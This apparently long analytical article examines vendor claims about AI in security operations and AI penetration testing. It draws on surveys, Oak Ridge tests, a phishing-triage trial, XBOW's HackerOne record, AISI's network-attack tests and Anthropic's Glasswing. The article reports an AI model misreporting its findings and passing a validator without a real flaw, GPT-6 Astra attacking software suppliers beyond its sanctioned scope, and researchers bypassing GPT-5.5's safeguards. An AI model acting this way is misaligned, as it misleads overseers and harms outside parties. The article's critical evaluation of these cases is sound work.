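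Researchers found that security teams mostly used AI tools for low-risk work, such as adding context to alerts, summarizing investigations and drafting reports. Many deployments had stalled in what they call "pilot purgatory", where a successful trial leads to a small production deployment, but people keep making the decisions and the product never takes on riskier work. Some experienced teams had built their own tools instead. Several detection engineering teams said that a well-prompted general-purpose model with access to internal documents did better than vendor products without that access.

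Chuvakin and Rochford also object to how vendors count adoption. Vendors often include customers who have only activated a feature, or survey respondents who are "considering" one, while practitioners described turning features on to evaluate them and then ignoring them during incidents. Rochford points out that analysts may see an AI summary on every alert without trusting any of them. Chuvakin wants vendors to make claims that customers could disprove, such as a mean time to verdict of 7 minutes for hijacked accounts in Amazon's cloud, instead of claims like "50% faster investigations" without a baseline or a type of alert.

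Chuvakin and Rochford's harshest charge is that vendors blame buyers' psychology for the limits of their own products. When a tool disappoints, they write, vendors tell customers that they are not "AI-ready", resist change or need to develop trust. They compare this to *When Prophecy Fails*, a classic study of how believers keep their faith after a prediction fails. The Conifers article, for example, says survey results were disappointing because SOC teams lack "the operational maturity to extract value from what they bought", and recommends a connected platform of the kind Conifers sells. Torq, another startup, says the main thing holding AI back "isn't capability. It's visibility." This excuse is slightly different, because failing to show its reasoning is a fault in the product.

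Vendors are sometimes right to blame disappointing results on a customer's lack of readiness. An agent can't investigate logins that the customer doesn't record, and a team that never connects the agent to its ticketing system will get little from it. This explanation is credible if the vendor named these requirements before the sale and the product performs as promised for customers who meet them. If the vendor gives the same explanation for every disappointed customer, it doesn't help buyers judge whether the product works.

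The study includes two cases in which AI did replace human work. At a large European company, an AI-driven managed detection and response service automated phishing triage and email header analysis within weeks, and the company reorganized its security team. Its security chief called the transition reactive and regretted not creating new positions sooner. At an American conservation charity with a single security practitioner, an AI SOC platform cost about half as much as the previous human-run service and investigated alerts in more depth. The charity's gain is plausible, since one person cannot watch alerts around the clock and had to buy help anyway.

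The study is qualitative, so it can show that some pilots stall and explain how, but not what share of deployments stall. People who post about security tools on Reddit may also be unhappier than those who don't. In one widely cited thread, a practitioner gave a language model 348 known false positives and one invented attack. The model was right 71 percent of the time and missed the attack. Labeling every alert harmless would have scored 99.7 percent and missed it too, so the accuracy figure is of little use to a buyer. The test was also anonymous and covered only one model, so it can't be used to judge the products now on sale.

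Both researchers have commercial interests in this market. Google Cloud sells AI security operations products, and Chuvakin announced "the era of the agentic SOC" and a move past the hype "into something real" in *Is Your SOC a "Frantic Triage Unit"?* (2026), a post for Google Cloud's community site. The study's observation that many organizations are waiting for AI to arrive inside their existing platforms also suits Google Cloud, which sells such a platform. Rochford wrote a report with the vendor Daylight Security, according to Security Boulevard's *Oliver Rochford in Collaboration With Daylight Security* (2026), and a buyers' guide in partnership with Prophet Security (Rochford and Bhajanka, *The Hype-Free CISO's Guide to Testing an AI SOC Solution*). Both men also benefit if the market grows, so these ties do not all favor a negative verdict.

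Other research supports the main finding. The research firm SACR interviewed 20 security leaders and practitioners, watched vendors' demonstrations and evaluated 18 products in depth. Its *AI SOC Technoscope Series* (2026) reports that investigation, summarization and adding context have become common across the market, but that products are far less consistent at taking controlled action and checking that it worked. SACR also warns that products that look alike in a demonstration can work very differently in production.

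### What the surveys counted

*State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) summarizes the Prophet Security survey that produced the two figures on human oversight, 57 percent and 30 percent. The research company ViB surveyed 250 security leaders and practitioners, and 40 percent said they run AI in their SOC. The summary gives oversight results for those users, so the two percentages appear to be based on about 100 answers. Even with a random sample of that size, the 57 percent figure would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

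The 57 percent are teams that "still require a human to review every verdict before closure". Respondents could evidently choose several answers, since 40 percent have senior analysts check a sample, 32 percent test verdicts against labeled data or simulated attacks, and 19 percent rely on accuracy figures from the vendor. Five percent have no formal process.

The 30 percent are teams that let AI carry out only low-risk actions automatically. Another 13 percent also allow medium-risk actions, so the 30 percent figure understates the share of teams that allow some automatic action, which is 43 percent. A further 44 percent let the AI recommend actions that a person then carries out, and 13 percent restrict it to reading and triage. No respondent allowed full unsupervised autonomy. Prophet's summary does not define "low-risk", and respondents may have understood it differently.

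The 57 percent who review every verdict and the 43 percent who allow automatic action may overlap, because a team can let its product quarantine an email at once and still have an analyst read the verdict before closing the case. Anyone quoting "57 percent" should say which survey question it comes from, because the same survey found that 57 percent of respondents expect AI to change SOC roles without changing headcount.

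Prophet has an interest in how readers interpret these numbers. Kohgadai, its director of product marketing, advises teams to use AI on the whole alert queue and to give it more autonomy as measurements justify it. Kohgadai also reports that 46 percent of teams that tried to build their own AI tools had replaced them, retired them or never got them into production. This figure is useful to compare with the views of the engineers in Chuvakin and Rochford's study who preferred their own tools, but Prophet sells a competing product.

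Another survey, the *SOC-CMM 2026 Maturity Report*, asked roughly 200 SOCs how much AI had helped them. It is named after a model that SOCs use to assess their own maturity, and it collected responses between late January and mid-March 2026. According to the Conifers article in The Hacker News, about 10 percent said AI had delivered excellent value, about 19 percent reported good value, and 71 percent reported "some value or none at all". The article does not separate the teams that got some value from those that got none, and "some" may mean more than a marginal benefit. The question also covered every kind of AI in a SOC, including general-purpose chatbots and older machine learning, so the results do not measure the value of AI SOC agents specifically.

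Conifers claims that the satisfied 10 percent share an architecture in which agents pass context to each other across every stage of the work. The article gives no figures for that comparison, but it reports that satisfaction was nearly the same for in-house, outsourced and hybrid SOCs.

*AI is Working in the SOC* (2026), published by the security company Rapid7, seems to contradict these results. In the survey it describes, 97 percent of 500 security professionals reported positive outcomes from AI. The research firm Omdia conducted the survey for Rapid7 in February and March (Rapid7, 2026), so the two surveys overlapped in time. The wording can explain much of the difference, because a team that got "some value" from AI belongs with the disappointed 71 percent in one survey and the satisfied 97 percent in the other.

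Estimates of adoption vary even more, depending on what each survey counts. Torq reports that 94 percent of organizations use AI in the SOC "in some capacity". In a 2026 survey by the training organization SANS, with 444 responses, 79 percent used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36 percent had built them into a defined workflow. Prophet puts the share running AI in the SOC at 40 percent. In 2025 Gartner estimated adoption of AI SOC agents specifically at 1 to 5 percent and placed them at the first stage of its Hype Cycle, a chart of how expectations of a technology rise and fall. SC Media's *Guide helps organizations evaluate AI in security operations centers* reports that Gartner had moved them to the "Peak of Inflated Expectations" by 2026. A vendor can quote the 94 percent as evidence that agents are widely adopted, but that figure would include a SOC that only uses a chatbot to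 polish its reports.

### Tests of commercial tools at Oak Ridge

Opinion surveys cannot show whether a product works, and independent tests of commercial products are rare. Some of the best came before today's language-model agents. The US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran a series of prize contests called Artificial Intelligence Applications to Autonomous Cybersecurity (AI ATAC). These contests show how much a result depends on the test, though they don't show what current AI can do.

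*AI ATAC 1*, by Bridges, Weber and colleagues, describes the first contest, in which the laboratory tested eight malware detectors on 100,000 files, half of them malicious. Six detectors ran on individual computers, as EDR software does, one watched network traffic, and one was a detection algorithm from a security vendor. In each trial, the researchers put a file on a fresh virtual computer, waited about 90 seconds to see whether the detector noticed it, then ran the file and waited again. They measured recall, the share of malicious files that a detector catches, and precision, the share of its alarms that are correct.

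Almost everything the products flagged was malicious, but they caught only about half of the malware, except for the network detector, which did much better. Many detected malware only in ordinary Windows programs, not in other types of file. Detectors that relied on signatures, or known patterns, caught about 4 percent of never-before-seen malware. Those based on machine learning caught about ten times as much but still missed most of it.

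The laboratory had reached similar results in *Beyond the Hype*, a smaller study that tested four products on 3,536 files. *Beyond the Hype* called the effectiveness of malware detectors "opaque" to buyers. Bridges and colleagues put the detection rates in that study at about 35 to 55 percent, compared with more than 99 percent in industry tests. They criticize the industry's tests as either small or too easy to reveal differences between products. A vendor could thus truthfully advertise a 99 percent detection rate for a product that would catch half as much malware in a harder test.

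The third contest covered security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) tools, which connect a SOC's other products and run playbooks. The US Navy funded the contest and paid the winner $750,000. *A Mathematical Framework for Evaluation of SOAR Tools with Limited Survey Data* (2021) describes the first phase, in which security operators rated 11 tools from vendor-supplied overviews. *Testing SOAR Tools in Use* (Bridges, Rice and colleagues, 2022) describes the test of six tools that followed. The 24 participants, 21 of them from Navy SOCs, spent more than 200 hours on realistic investigations with and without the tools.

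Four of the six tools clearly shortened investigations, and none lengthened them. But with every tool, the written record of the investigation was less accurate and complete than when analysts worked by hand, partly because the tools filled in some fields only in some cases. Before the test, analysts wanted automation more than any other feature. Afterward, several worried about having too much of it, and one insisted that people should review tickets before closing them. The researchers lacked the time to configure each product fully, so a buyer who did so might have got better results.

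The analysts tended slightly to prefer the tools they performed worse with. Their favorite tool gave only mediocre speed and poor tickets, while the fastest tool got middling ratings. This is a good reason to be cautious about survey answers on AI's value and about any purchase based on a demonstration.

Both contests compared commercial products, but the vendors took part on condition of anonymity, so a buyer could learn what to expect from malware detectors or SOAR tools as a class but not which one to choose. Neither contest measured how much a customer could safely cut back on checking a product's decisions, even though the name of the series includes the word "autonomous".

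### Analysts working with AI

Newer studies measure the difference an AI assistant makes to analysts' work. The most rigorous tests a Microsoft agent that sorts emails employees have reported as phishing. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), a Microsoft employee, reports that the company randomly divided 167 outside analysts into three groups and gave each analyst 25 emails to judge. One group worked without the agent. Another saw the emails in the agent's order, with its verdicts and reasons. The third got the same order but did not know that AI was involved.

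In Bono's headline result, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Bono calculated this from the analysts' results on emails the agent had flagged, assuming that nobody reads the rest because the product closes them itself. Bono attributes 83 percent of the measured gain to hiding the supposedly harmless emails and 17 percent to the agent's verdicts and explanations. If 12 of every 100 reported emails are malicious, a perfect filter leaves an analyst 12 to read instead of 100, so the analyst finds about eight times as many malicious emails per minute without getting any better at the job.

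The figure of 6.5 also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes. It made none on the 93 emails behind the estimate, but Microsoft internally measured both its precision and its recall at around 80 percent on larger samples. At that accuracy the gain falls to 5 times, or about 3 times if a fifth of the reported emails are malicious, though both are still large savings.

Those savings may come with more missed malicious emails. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, of which 118 are malicious, the same proportion as in the trial. Analysts without the agent caught 79 percent of malicious emails, so they would miss about 25. Analysts working with an agent of 80 percent accuracy caught 70 percent, so about 35 would be missed, including 24 that the agent closed before any person saw them. The difference in the trial was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a real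 loss. Bono defends the automatic closing partly by arguing that analysts tended to agree with the agent's "harmless" verdicts anyway.

This is good evidence for autonomy in one narrow task, but it comes from the company that sells the product. Microsoft tested the agent before its general release, and Bono expected accuracy to improve, so the current error rates may differ. The trial compared the agent with manual work, not with rival products.

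*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of an AI assistant in daily use. Two doctoral students worked as analysts in a university's SOC for about 14 months and built the assistant around the work they saw there. Given an alert, it checks outside addresses against threat intelligence, finds which internal machine contacted them, identifies the device's owner and drafts a report. It can only read data, so a mistake wastes an investigation but changes nothing in the university's systems. For the last four months, experienced analysts could choose to use it.

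Analysts reused the assistant's output in their closing reports in more than 90 percent of cases. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30 to 50 percent of their time per ticket. Banstola and colleagues conclude that analysts adopted the assistant because they could easily check its evidence. For instance, after analysts requested it, the assistant began adding screenshots of the pages it had consulted. Analysts could also rewrite its instructions to suit their habits.

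The estimate of time saved is weaker than the figure on reuse because it compares recorded times with the analysts' own guesses about how long manual work takes, and the study had no control group. Reuse, however, does not prove that the output was correct. The people who built the assistant also evaluated it, and they worked alongside its users. Still, the study shows a language-model agent doing useful work for months without any authority to act. Banstola and colleagues write that there is "little documentation beyond marketing materials" on how commercial AI SOC assistants operate, and they did not test any of those products.

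More interaction with an AI does not always help. In a small user study of a research prototype, *ContextBuddy* (2025), participants classified 65.4 percent of alerts correctly on their own and 86.5 percent with a single round of guidance from the AI. They took 187 seconds per alert on their own and 142 with the guidance. When they could go back and forth with the AI, their accuracy was 65.4 percent, the same as without it, but this condition always came last, which may have affected the result.

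### Benchmarks for defensive agents

Benchmarks test AI systems on a fixed set of tasks with known answers. They are cheaper than field studies and easier to repeat when a new model comes out, but they usually leave out the people and much of the work around those tasks.

*SIR-Bench* (2026) tests how an agent investigates security incidents. Over ten runs, one agent recognized an average of 97.1 percent of 475 real threats and rejected an average of 73.4 percent of 319 false alarms. The paper puts the typical ranges for human analysts at 85 to 90 percent of threats and 70 to 80 percent of false alarms, but those ranges come from general operational data, so the comparison is only rough.

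About 60 percent of the cases in this benchmark were real threats, a share thousands of times higher than in the large SOC that Ndichu and colleagues describe. If only one of 10,000 alerts were a real attack, an agent that wrongly escalates 26.6 percent of harmless alerts would send analysts about 2,660 false alarms. The benchmark's harmless alerts may be harder to classify than everyday ones, so the real number could be lower. A buyer who sees "97 percent detection" in an advertisement also needs the false-alarm rate to know how many people the SOC will still need.

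Other benchmarks cover other parts of the job. Meta's *CyberSOCEval* (2025) tests whether language models can analyze malware and reason about threat intelligence. *Open Security Benchmark* (Engelberg, Arenzon and Goldberg, 2026) describes ExCyTIn-Bench, which rewards step-by-step investigation in a simulated SOC. They argue that realistic environments for defensive benchmarks are scarce because companies keep their systems private and these systems combine products from many vendors. Testing AI on attacks is easier because researchers can share deliberately vulnerable systems.

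Employees of Sola Security, a vendor, created a benchmark in which an agent searches a frozen copy of an invented company's accounts, permissions and settings to answer questions about weaknesses. The agent has to work out for itself that, for example, a person in the staff database and a user in the cloud are the same individual. Companies can also run the test privately on their own data. The benchmark covers only assessment, in which the agent reads and reports, although its creators hope to extend it to fixing problems.

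These benchmarks test language models or particular agents and do not compare the AI SOC products on sale. A product's results also depend on its connections to the customer's tools, the information it has about the business and the actions it may take without approval. A high score is good evidence that the underlying AI can do a task, but a low score for a model from 2025 is weak evidence about a product that now runs on a much stronger one.

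### People behind an AI service

Hidden human work can make an AI service look more autonomous in trials and surveys than its software is. In a typical arrangement, the software would give each alert a verdict and a confidence estimate, then send the doubtful ones to the vendor's analysts. The analysts would correct the mistakes, and the customer would receive a single list of verdicts. Any accuracy the customer measured would be that of the software and analysts combined.

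Many customers want both AI and human expertise. In Omdia's survey for Rapid7, 86 percent wanted AI-enabled managed detection and response, and human expertise was among their demands. There is little public evidence of how often vendors of SOC products hide their analysts' part in the work. SACR addresses this only indirectly, observing that the choice between running a product in-house and buying it as a service shifts staffing and accountability among the customer, the software provider and the service operator.

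Success in a pilot may not last if it depended on human review. Suppose a vendor has 10 customers with 1,000 alerts a day each, and its analysts review the 5 percent that the software finds hardest. At 10 minutes per alert, these 500 reviews take 83 hours, a day's work for about ten analysts. With 100 customers, the vendor needs over a hundred analysts to maintain the same quality. If it keeps only ten, they can review just one alert in 200, and the verdicts customers get are closer to what the software would produce alone.

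Hidden human review could also explain the European company's results in Chuvakin and Rochford's study. The company's security team no longer handled phishing triage, but some of the work may have gone to the provider's analysts rather than to software.

### When fewer alerts mean fewer warnings

Merlin Gillespie, chief technology officer of the security firm Cybanetix, told Help Net Security that alert reduction is the figure vendors cite most often and the one most likely to hide risk. The number of alerts can fall because the product has become better at recognizing harmless events, or because it suppresses signals an analyst would want to see.

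A product can reduce alerts in several ways, some safer than others. If it groups 40 alerts about one infected laptop into a single case, analysts have 39 fewer items to open and lose no information, as long as they can still see all 40. If it closes alerts it classifies as harmless and records its reasons, it may dismiss a real attack, but someone can find the error later. The riskiest way is to raise the threshold for alerts or switch off a detection rule, because a real attack may then produce no alert to review.

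Suppressing one signal can also make the next one look harmless. In the stolen account example, if the product hides the 3 a.m. login because it classifies it as business travel, an analyst who sees only the mail-forwarding rule may assume an employee set it up for convenience. The product has halved the number of alerts but hidden the connection between them. Gillespie's remedy is traceability, because analysts must still do much of the work of validating the AI's conclusions until they can reproduce and question them.

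Human teams also suppress signals. In Prophet's survey, the average organization left about 28 percent of its alerts uninvestigated, and 60 percent of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved to matter. Forty percent had turned off a detection rule, or said they might, because they lacked the staff to handle its alerts. Kohgadai has a commercial interest in these numbers, but the problem is familiar to most SOCs. An agent that examines every alert and wrongly dismisses a few attacks may still catch more attacks than a team that leaves a quarter of its alerts unopened.

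## Claims about AI that finds and exploits software flaws

A vendor of AI penetration testing can prove its claims more easily than a vendor of SOC agents. A working attack proves that the flaw was real, whereas nobody may learn for months that a SOC agent dismissed a genuine alert. Penetration testing therefore offers some of the best public evidence of what AI can do alone. But that evidence bears on three separate claims: that a model can do a task alone in a test, that a product does it alone in a customer's systems, and that the whole job, from choosing a target to fixing the flaw, gets done without people.

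### XBOW on HackerOne

In June 2025 the startup XBOW announced that its AI had taken first place on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to look for flaws in their systems, often for a payment called a bug bounty. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* describes the product as "a fully autonomous AI-driven penetration tester" that "requires no human input". XBOW had first tested it on hacking puzzles, 104 realistic exercises of its own and open-source programs, according to Waisman's *XBOW on HackerOne* (2025). HackerOne was harder because the targets were live company systems and XBOW had no inside information about them.

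XBOW submitted nearly 1,060 reports, with these outcomes at the time of the post:

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Triaged (acknowledged, mostly without a fix) | 303 |
| Duplicate | 208 |
| Informative | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |

In the same post, XBOW writes that the companies confirmed every submission as a real, actionable issue, but its own figures contradict this. Of the 886 reports that had an outcome, companies accepted 433, or 49 percent. Another 23 percent were duplicates, which usually means the flaw was real but someone else had reported it first. Companies marked the other 28 percent as "informative" or "not applicable". XBOW explains that many of the informative reports went to companies whose rules exclude certain kinds of flaw.

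XBOW's record is strong, although it owes more to volume than to difficulty. Companies rated a third of the flaws it reported in the latest 90 days as high or critical. Michiel Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne, said in CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* that such tools "excel in volume" but not yet in business impact. HackerOne also began to rank companies separately from individuals, because XBOW had a funded team behind it.

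XBOW's staff did work that the phrase "no human input" leaves out. They helped interpret each company's testing rules and built a scoring system to pick promising targets. One company removed XBOW from its program because the program did not allow automatic scanners. XBOW's security team also reviewed every finding before submission. Oege de Moor, the founder, told CyberScoop that if a task took more than 100 attempts, engineers needed to adjust the system.

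### What automatic validators can confirm

Language models often report flaws that don't exist. Real flaws are rare, like real attacks among a SOC's alerts, so even an accurate model would raise mostly false alarms. XBOW researcher Dolan-Gavitt explained in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (2025) that letting the model confirm its own findings did not solve the problem. In one case, the model reported reading a target's password file when it had read its own.

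XBOW responded with the validator, a program that asks the AI for evidence and checks it, usually with ordinary code. For some flaws, XBOW hides a long random string where no attacker should be able to reach it. If the AI returns the string, it must have got in, because nobody could guess the string. For a flaw that would let an attacker run code in a visitor's browser, the validator opens the page in a browser and checks whether the code runs.

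Such checks work less well when a flaw depends on what the owner meant to allow. Some home storage devices are designed to let users read any file, so an AI that reads one hasn't found a flaw. An online shop that pays the same refund twice has a serious flaw, but software that hasn't been given the shop's rules may miss it because every step appears normal. For these problems, XBOW's researchers placed the random strings by hand, which takes work on each target. Validators can also accept false findings. Dolan-Gavitt describes three occasions when the AI found a way to pass the browser check without a real flaw.

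XBOW now uses AI to confirm some of its findings. Its product page says that it confirms findings "deterministically" (with fixed code that gives the same answer every time) in all generally available classes of flaw. But XBOW's documentation page *Vulnerability classification* lists several generally available classes that an AI agent confirms, including business logic errors and weak password recovery. XBOW also promises customers "no false positives" among validated findings, which is much harder to guarantee when a language model does the checking. Today's models may well be good enough for this, and Dolan-Gavitt expected in 2025 that non-AI checks might become unnecessary.

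A validator also cannot detect flaws that the product missed. *Comparing AI Application Security Testing Platforms*, by the security firm Doyensec, describes a side-by-side test of XBOW and a competitor, Aikido, in which Doyensec checked every finding by hand. According to Aikido, its product found 49 verified flaws in two applications and XBOW found 31, with only 3 in common. Together they found 77, so XBOW missed at least 46 and Aikido at least 28. Aikido's product had the applications' source code and XBOW's did not, which probably explains much of the difference. The small overlap also suggests that both missed further flaws. Customers would therefore be wrong to take "no false positives" to mean that they don't need another test.

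### The dispute over the staff review

Mayoral-Vilches, whose employer develops a rival tool, argues that XBOW was only semi-autonomous on HackerOne. People checked its reports before anyone else saw them, which he takes as a sign that the AI needed a human safeguard. He dismisses validators as scripted tests that strengthen automation without proving autonomy. He also complains that XBOW's published examples leave out details outsiders need to judge how much the AI did by itself.

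The best defense of XBOW's claim to autonomy is that HackerOne's policy on automated tools required the human review, so the review doesn't show that the AI needed help. If the AI found and exploited a flaw before any person looked at it, a later check could not have contributed to the discovery. XBOW says that software alone produced all the findings, and de Moor says the product needs only a web address and perhaps some login details, and then "off it goes". Casey Ellis, founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, likewise called XBOW's workflow "autonomous within the scope you set for it".

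This reply succeeds for finding flaws. Mayoral-Vilches's point about validators is weak, because a scripted check that replaces a human check reduces the product's need for people. He also objects that human developers designed the system and its decision logic, but by that standard no software could be autonomous. However, the reply does not justify the advertisement, because XBOW's staff chose the targets and had to do the review, even if HackerOne required it for its own reasons.

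How much the review contributed depends on how many findings the staff rejected, which XBOW did not disclose in its post. De Moor put the false positive rate at between 0 and 10 percent, depending on the type of flaw. At 10 percent, the staff would have rejected about 120 of some 1,180 findings and submitted the other 1,060. At 0 percent, the review would have been a formality. A vendor could settle such a dispute by publishing the number of rejected findings and the hours its staff spent on them.

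### The AI Security Institute's network test

Later evidence points against Mayoral-Vilches's 2025 claim that complex attacks with many steps often required intuition that AI lacked. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack would take people an estimated 20 hours. The model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and, AISI reports, completed 22 steps on average.

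AISI then spent five months on Zero Energy, a much harder network that it built with the security firm SpecterOps. It followed many recommended defensive practices and did not deliberately leave a way in. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had compromised the network without human help in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the network to withstand attack for much longer.

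The models received only a goal. They did original security research and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier simulated networks. This was autonomous work on a hard task by any of the definitions that vendors and their critics use.

The test conditions limit how far the result applies to real companies. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists them:

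- OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off.
- The network had automated endpoint protection, but no SOC and nobody, human or AI, to respond to the attack.
- A setup error gave the models better access at the start than AISI had intended.
- One Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest updates.
- The network was small and entirely on the company's premises, with no cloud services or real users.

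The absence of defenders in AISI's test matters most to anyone who wants to know whether a company could survive such an attack. The test cannot show whether a security operations center (SOC) would have noticed an intruder during a 15-hour run or missed the alert among thousands of others. The lack of a SOC matters less for penetration testing, because a customer who has authorized the test will often let it continue after an alert. Other conditions held the models back, and a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could have improved their results.

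Other tests confirm the jump but show more failures. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, up from 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but still failed 62 percent of them. Irregular is a testing company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation.

### From a model to a product

A vendor that builds on such a model can't assume its product will match the model's test results. AISI tested the models with their safeguards off, but a product that uses the public version may have requests refused unless the laboratory grants the vendor special access. A product also must avoid damaging systems in use. According to its product page, XBOW has a "safety judge" that reviews every action and blocks destructive commands. These limits make the product safer but may also lead it to find fewer flaws.

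Another reason XBOW's 2025 results are a poor guide to its present product is that the company now sends each task to whichever model is best at it and replaces models every few months. XBOW says this arrangement, together with its validators and controls, sets its product apart from a bare model: "Frontier models find vulnerabilities. XBOW proves them." This pitch makes sense for a vendor whose customers can rent a capable model directly, and it relies less on the AI's independence than the 2025 advertisement did.

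XBOW still promises "fully autonomous attacks" on its product page. Under that heading, it explains that the customer sets the scope, the testing hours and how far an attack may go. It adds that "findings are reviewed before you see them", but doesn't specify whether people or software review them. Customers can also have a person approve the first run. To test hundreds of applications, they need working credentials, network access and a list of targets, and XBOW's onboarding team helps with all three. The attack may well run without anyone's help, but buyers have to budget for the preparation.

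Preparing for an automated attack can take longer than the attack itself. In November 2025, XBOW sold an on-demand test called Lightspeed, promising "no scoping, meetings, or delays". Doyensec used Lightspeed in its comparison, and Aikido says that XBOW's part of the work required 22 support emails and three restarts after crashes, and that one report arrived eleven days after the work began. Aikido is a competitor, and XBOW withdrew Lightspeed in July 2026, so this account may not describe what customers get now. It still describes human work that a count of autonomous attacks would not include.

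Bureau Veritas Cybersecurity's *AI-Augmented Pentesting* describes a service that combines XBOW with human testers. People lead every engagement, investigate leads the AI could not confirm and test business logic, and a senior colleague reviews the results. Bureau Veritas earns money from its testers, so it has a reason to consider them necessary. But XBOW has made similar statements. Two months after claiming that the product needed no human input, Waisman wrote that it "isn't here to replace pentesters or researchers".

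### From finding a flaw to fixing it

A software flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it, no matter how independently an AI found it. When XBOW searched open-source programs, it reported 174 flaws and had a backlog of about 650 more. Dolan-Gavitt said the hardest part to automate was finding the software's maintainers and sending them reports.

The same problem appears on a larger scale in Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to let selected organizations search important software for flaws with its Mythos model. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it has found in open-source software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined the figures for November 2, when Anthropic reported 37,966 findings and had listed 7,349 of them in the ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers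 Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 5,276 remain after removing duplicates and withdrawn entries. Of these, Anthropic had reported 4,866 to maintainers, had not yet reported 193, and had marked 217 as fixed. In the previous eight weeks, total findings had grown by nearly 12,000, but fixes had risen by only 15.

VulnCheck, itself a security vendor, calls these numbers damning and suspects that Glasswing was an overhyped marketing campaign. Part of this criticism is overstated. The 37,966 findings are candidates the model generated, and no person has checked most of them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that outside reviewers examined 6,376 and confirmed 94.2 percent of them. VulnCheck doubts that rate because of the many duplicates, but a duplicate is usually a real flaw that someone else also found. VulnCheck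 also points out that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic. That could mean the flaws were unimportant, or that defenders fixed them before attackers could use them.

The count of 217 fixes is probably too low as well. VulnCheck found more than twice as many published flaws credited to Anthropic and notes that Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, adds that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. The ledger is therefore a poor measure of Glasswing's total benefit, though it is better evidence of where unfinished work accumulates.

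Work piles up wherever a person has to make a decision. In October, Anthropic acknowledged in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". By November, some 31,600 candidates had no outside review. If an expert needed one hour to review each, the backlog would occupy 18 people for a year, not counting the time to write, test and install repairs.

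Anthropic responded with a free scanner that lets maintainers request a search and judge the results themselves. This speeds up reporting but leaves the checking to maintainers, who are often volunteers. By November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 reports. They rejected 19 as not being security flaws and rated the other six as low in severity. One carefully examined project is too small a sample to contradict the 94.2 percent figure, which comes from findings that people had reviewed, but it shows what maintainers may face without that review.

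AI may take over more of this work. The systems in DARPA's contest wrote accepted patches for most of the flaws they found, so writing a repair is no longer the main obstacle. A maintainer still has to decide whether the repair breaks something else, and thousands of companies then have to install it. A vendor that advertises "autonomous vulnerability management" based on a model's discoveries would be claiming that AI can do all this without people, which Anthropic never claimed about Glasswing.

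### AI laboratories as sellers of security

Anthropic and OpenAI supply the models behind many security products and compete with the companies that make those products. Anthropic sells Claude Security to business customers, who pay for usage and for a premium seat for each user. A report from either company that its model has found thousands of serious flaws is therefore an advertisement as well as research and a public warning.

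AI laboratories gain from stressing their models' power because security teams and investors want the strongest model. Stressing restraint also helps them, since governments and cautious customers want assurance that the model won't help criminals or exceed its instructions. One announcement can serve both purposes. When Anthropic limited Mythos to selected partners, it presented the model as unusually capable and itself as unusually careful. OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the cyber abilities of both Astra models can likewise worry regulators and attract buyers of penetration tests.

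A commercial motive doesn't make such statements false, and outside tests can help show whether they are true. AISI's April result supported Anthropic's claim that Mythos was a real advance, and its December result supported OpenAI's rating. AISI also tested GPT-5.5, which OpenAI was already selling to the public. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* took the result as a sign that Anthropic's restrictions had been unnecessary. But AISI's researchers took only six hours to develop a method that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious request they tried, which is a fair argument for limiting access.

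Vendors' claims that their models refuse harmful requests need as much scrutiny as their claims about what the models can do. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests in tests that tried to bypass its safeguards, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of eight attempts would succeed would be about half. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI monitors accounts, so the true risk could be much lower or higher.

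Buyers need to know whether an agent stays within its permitted scope. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope. Yet AISI reported in September 2026 that in its simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both may be correct, since the tests covered different situations. A company that lets such a model attack its systems should enforce the limits outside the model, for example with credentials that work only on the systems under test.

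## How autonomy claims change the oversight buyers keep

A company that buys an AI security product has to decide how much of the product's work people will check. A vendor's claim of autonomy can influence that decision even if it includes no accuracy figure. Buyers tend to assume that a vendor wouldn't let a product act alone if it were often wrong, so they take "autonomous" to imply a low error rate. They then expect checks to find little, which gives them a reason to pay for fewer checks.

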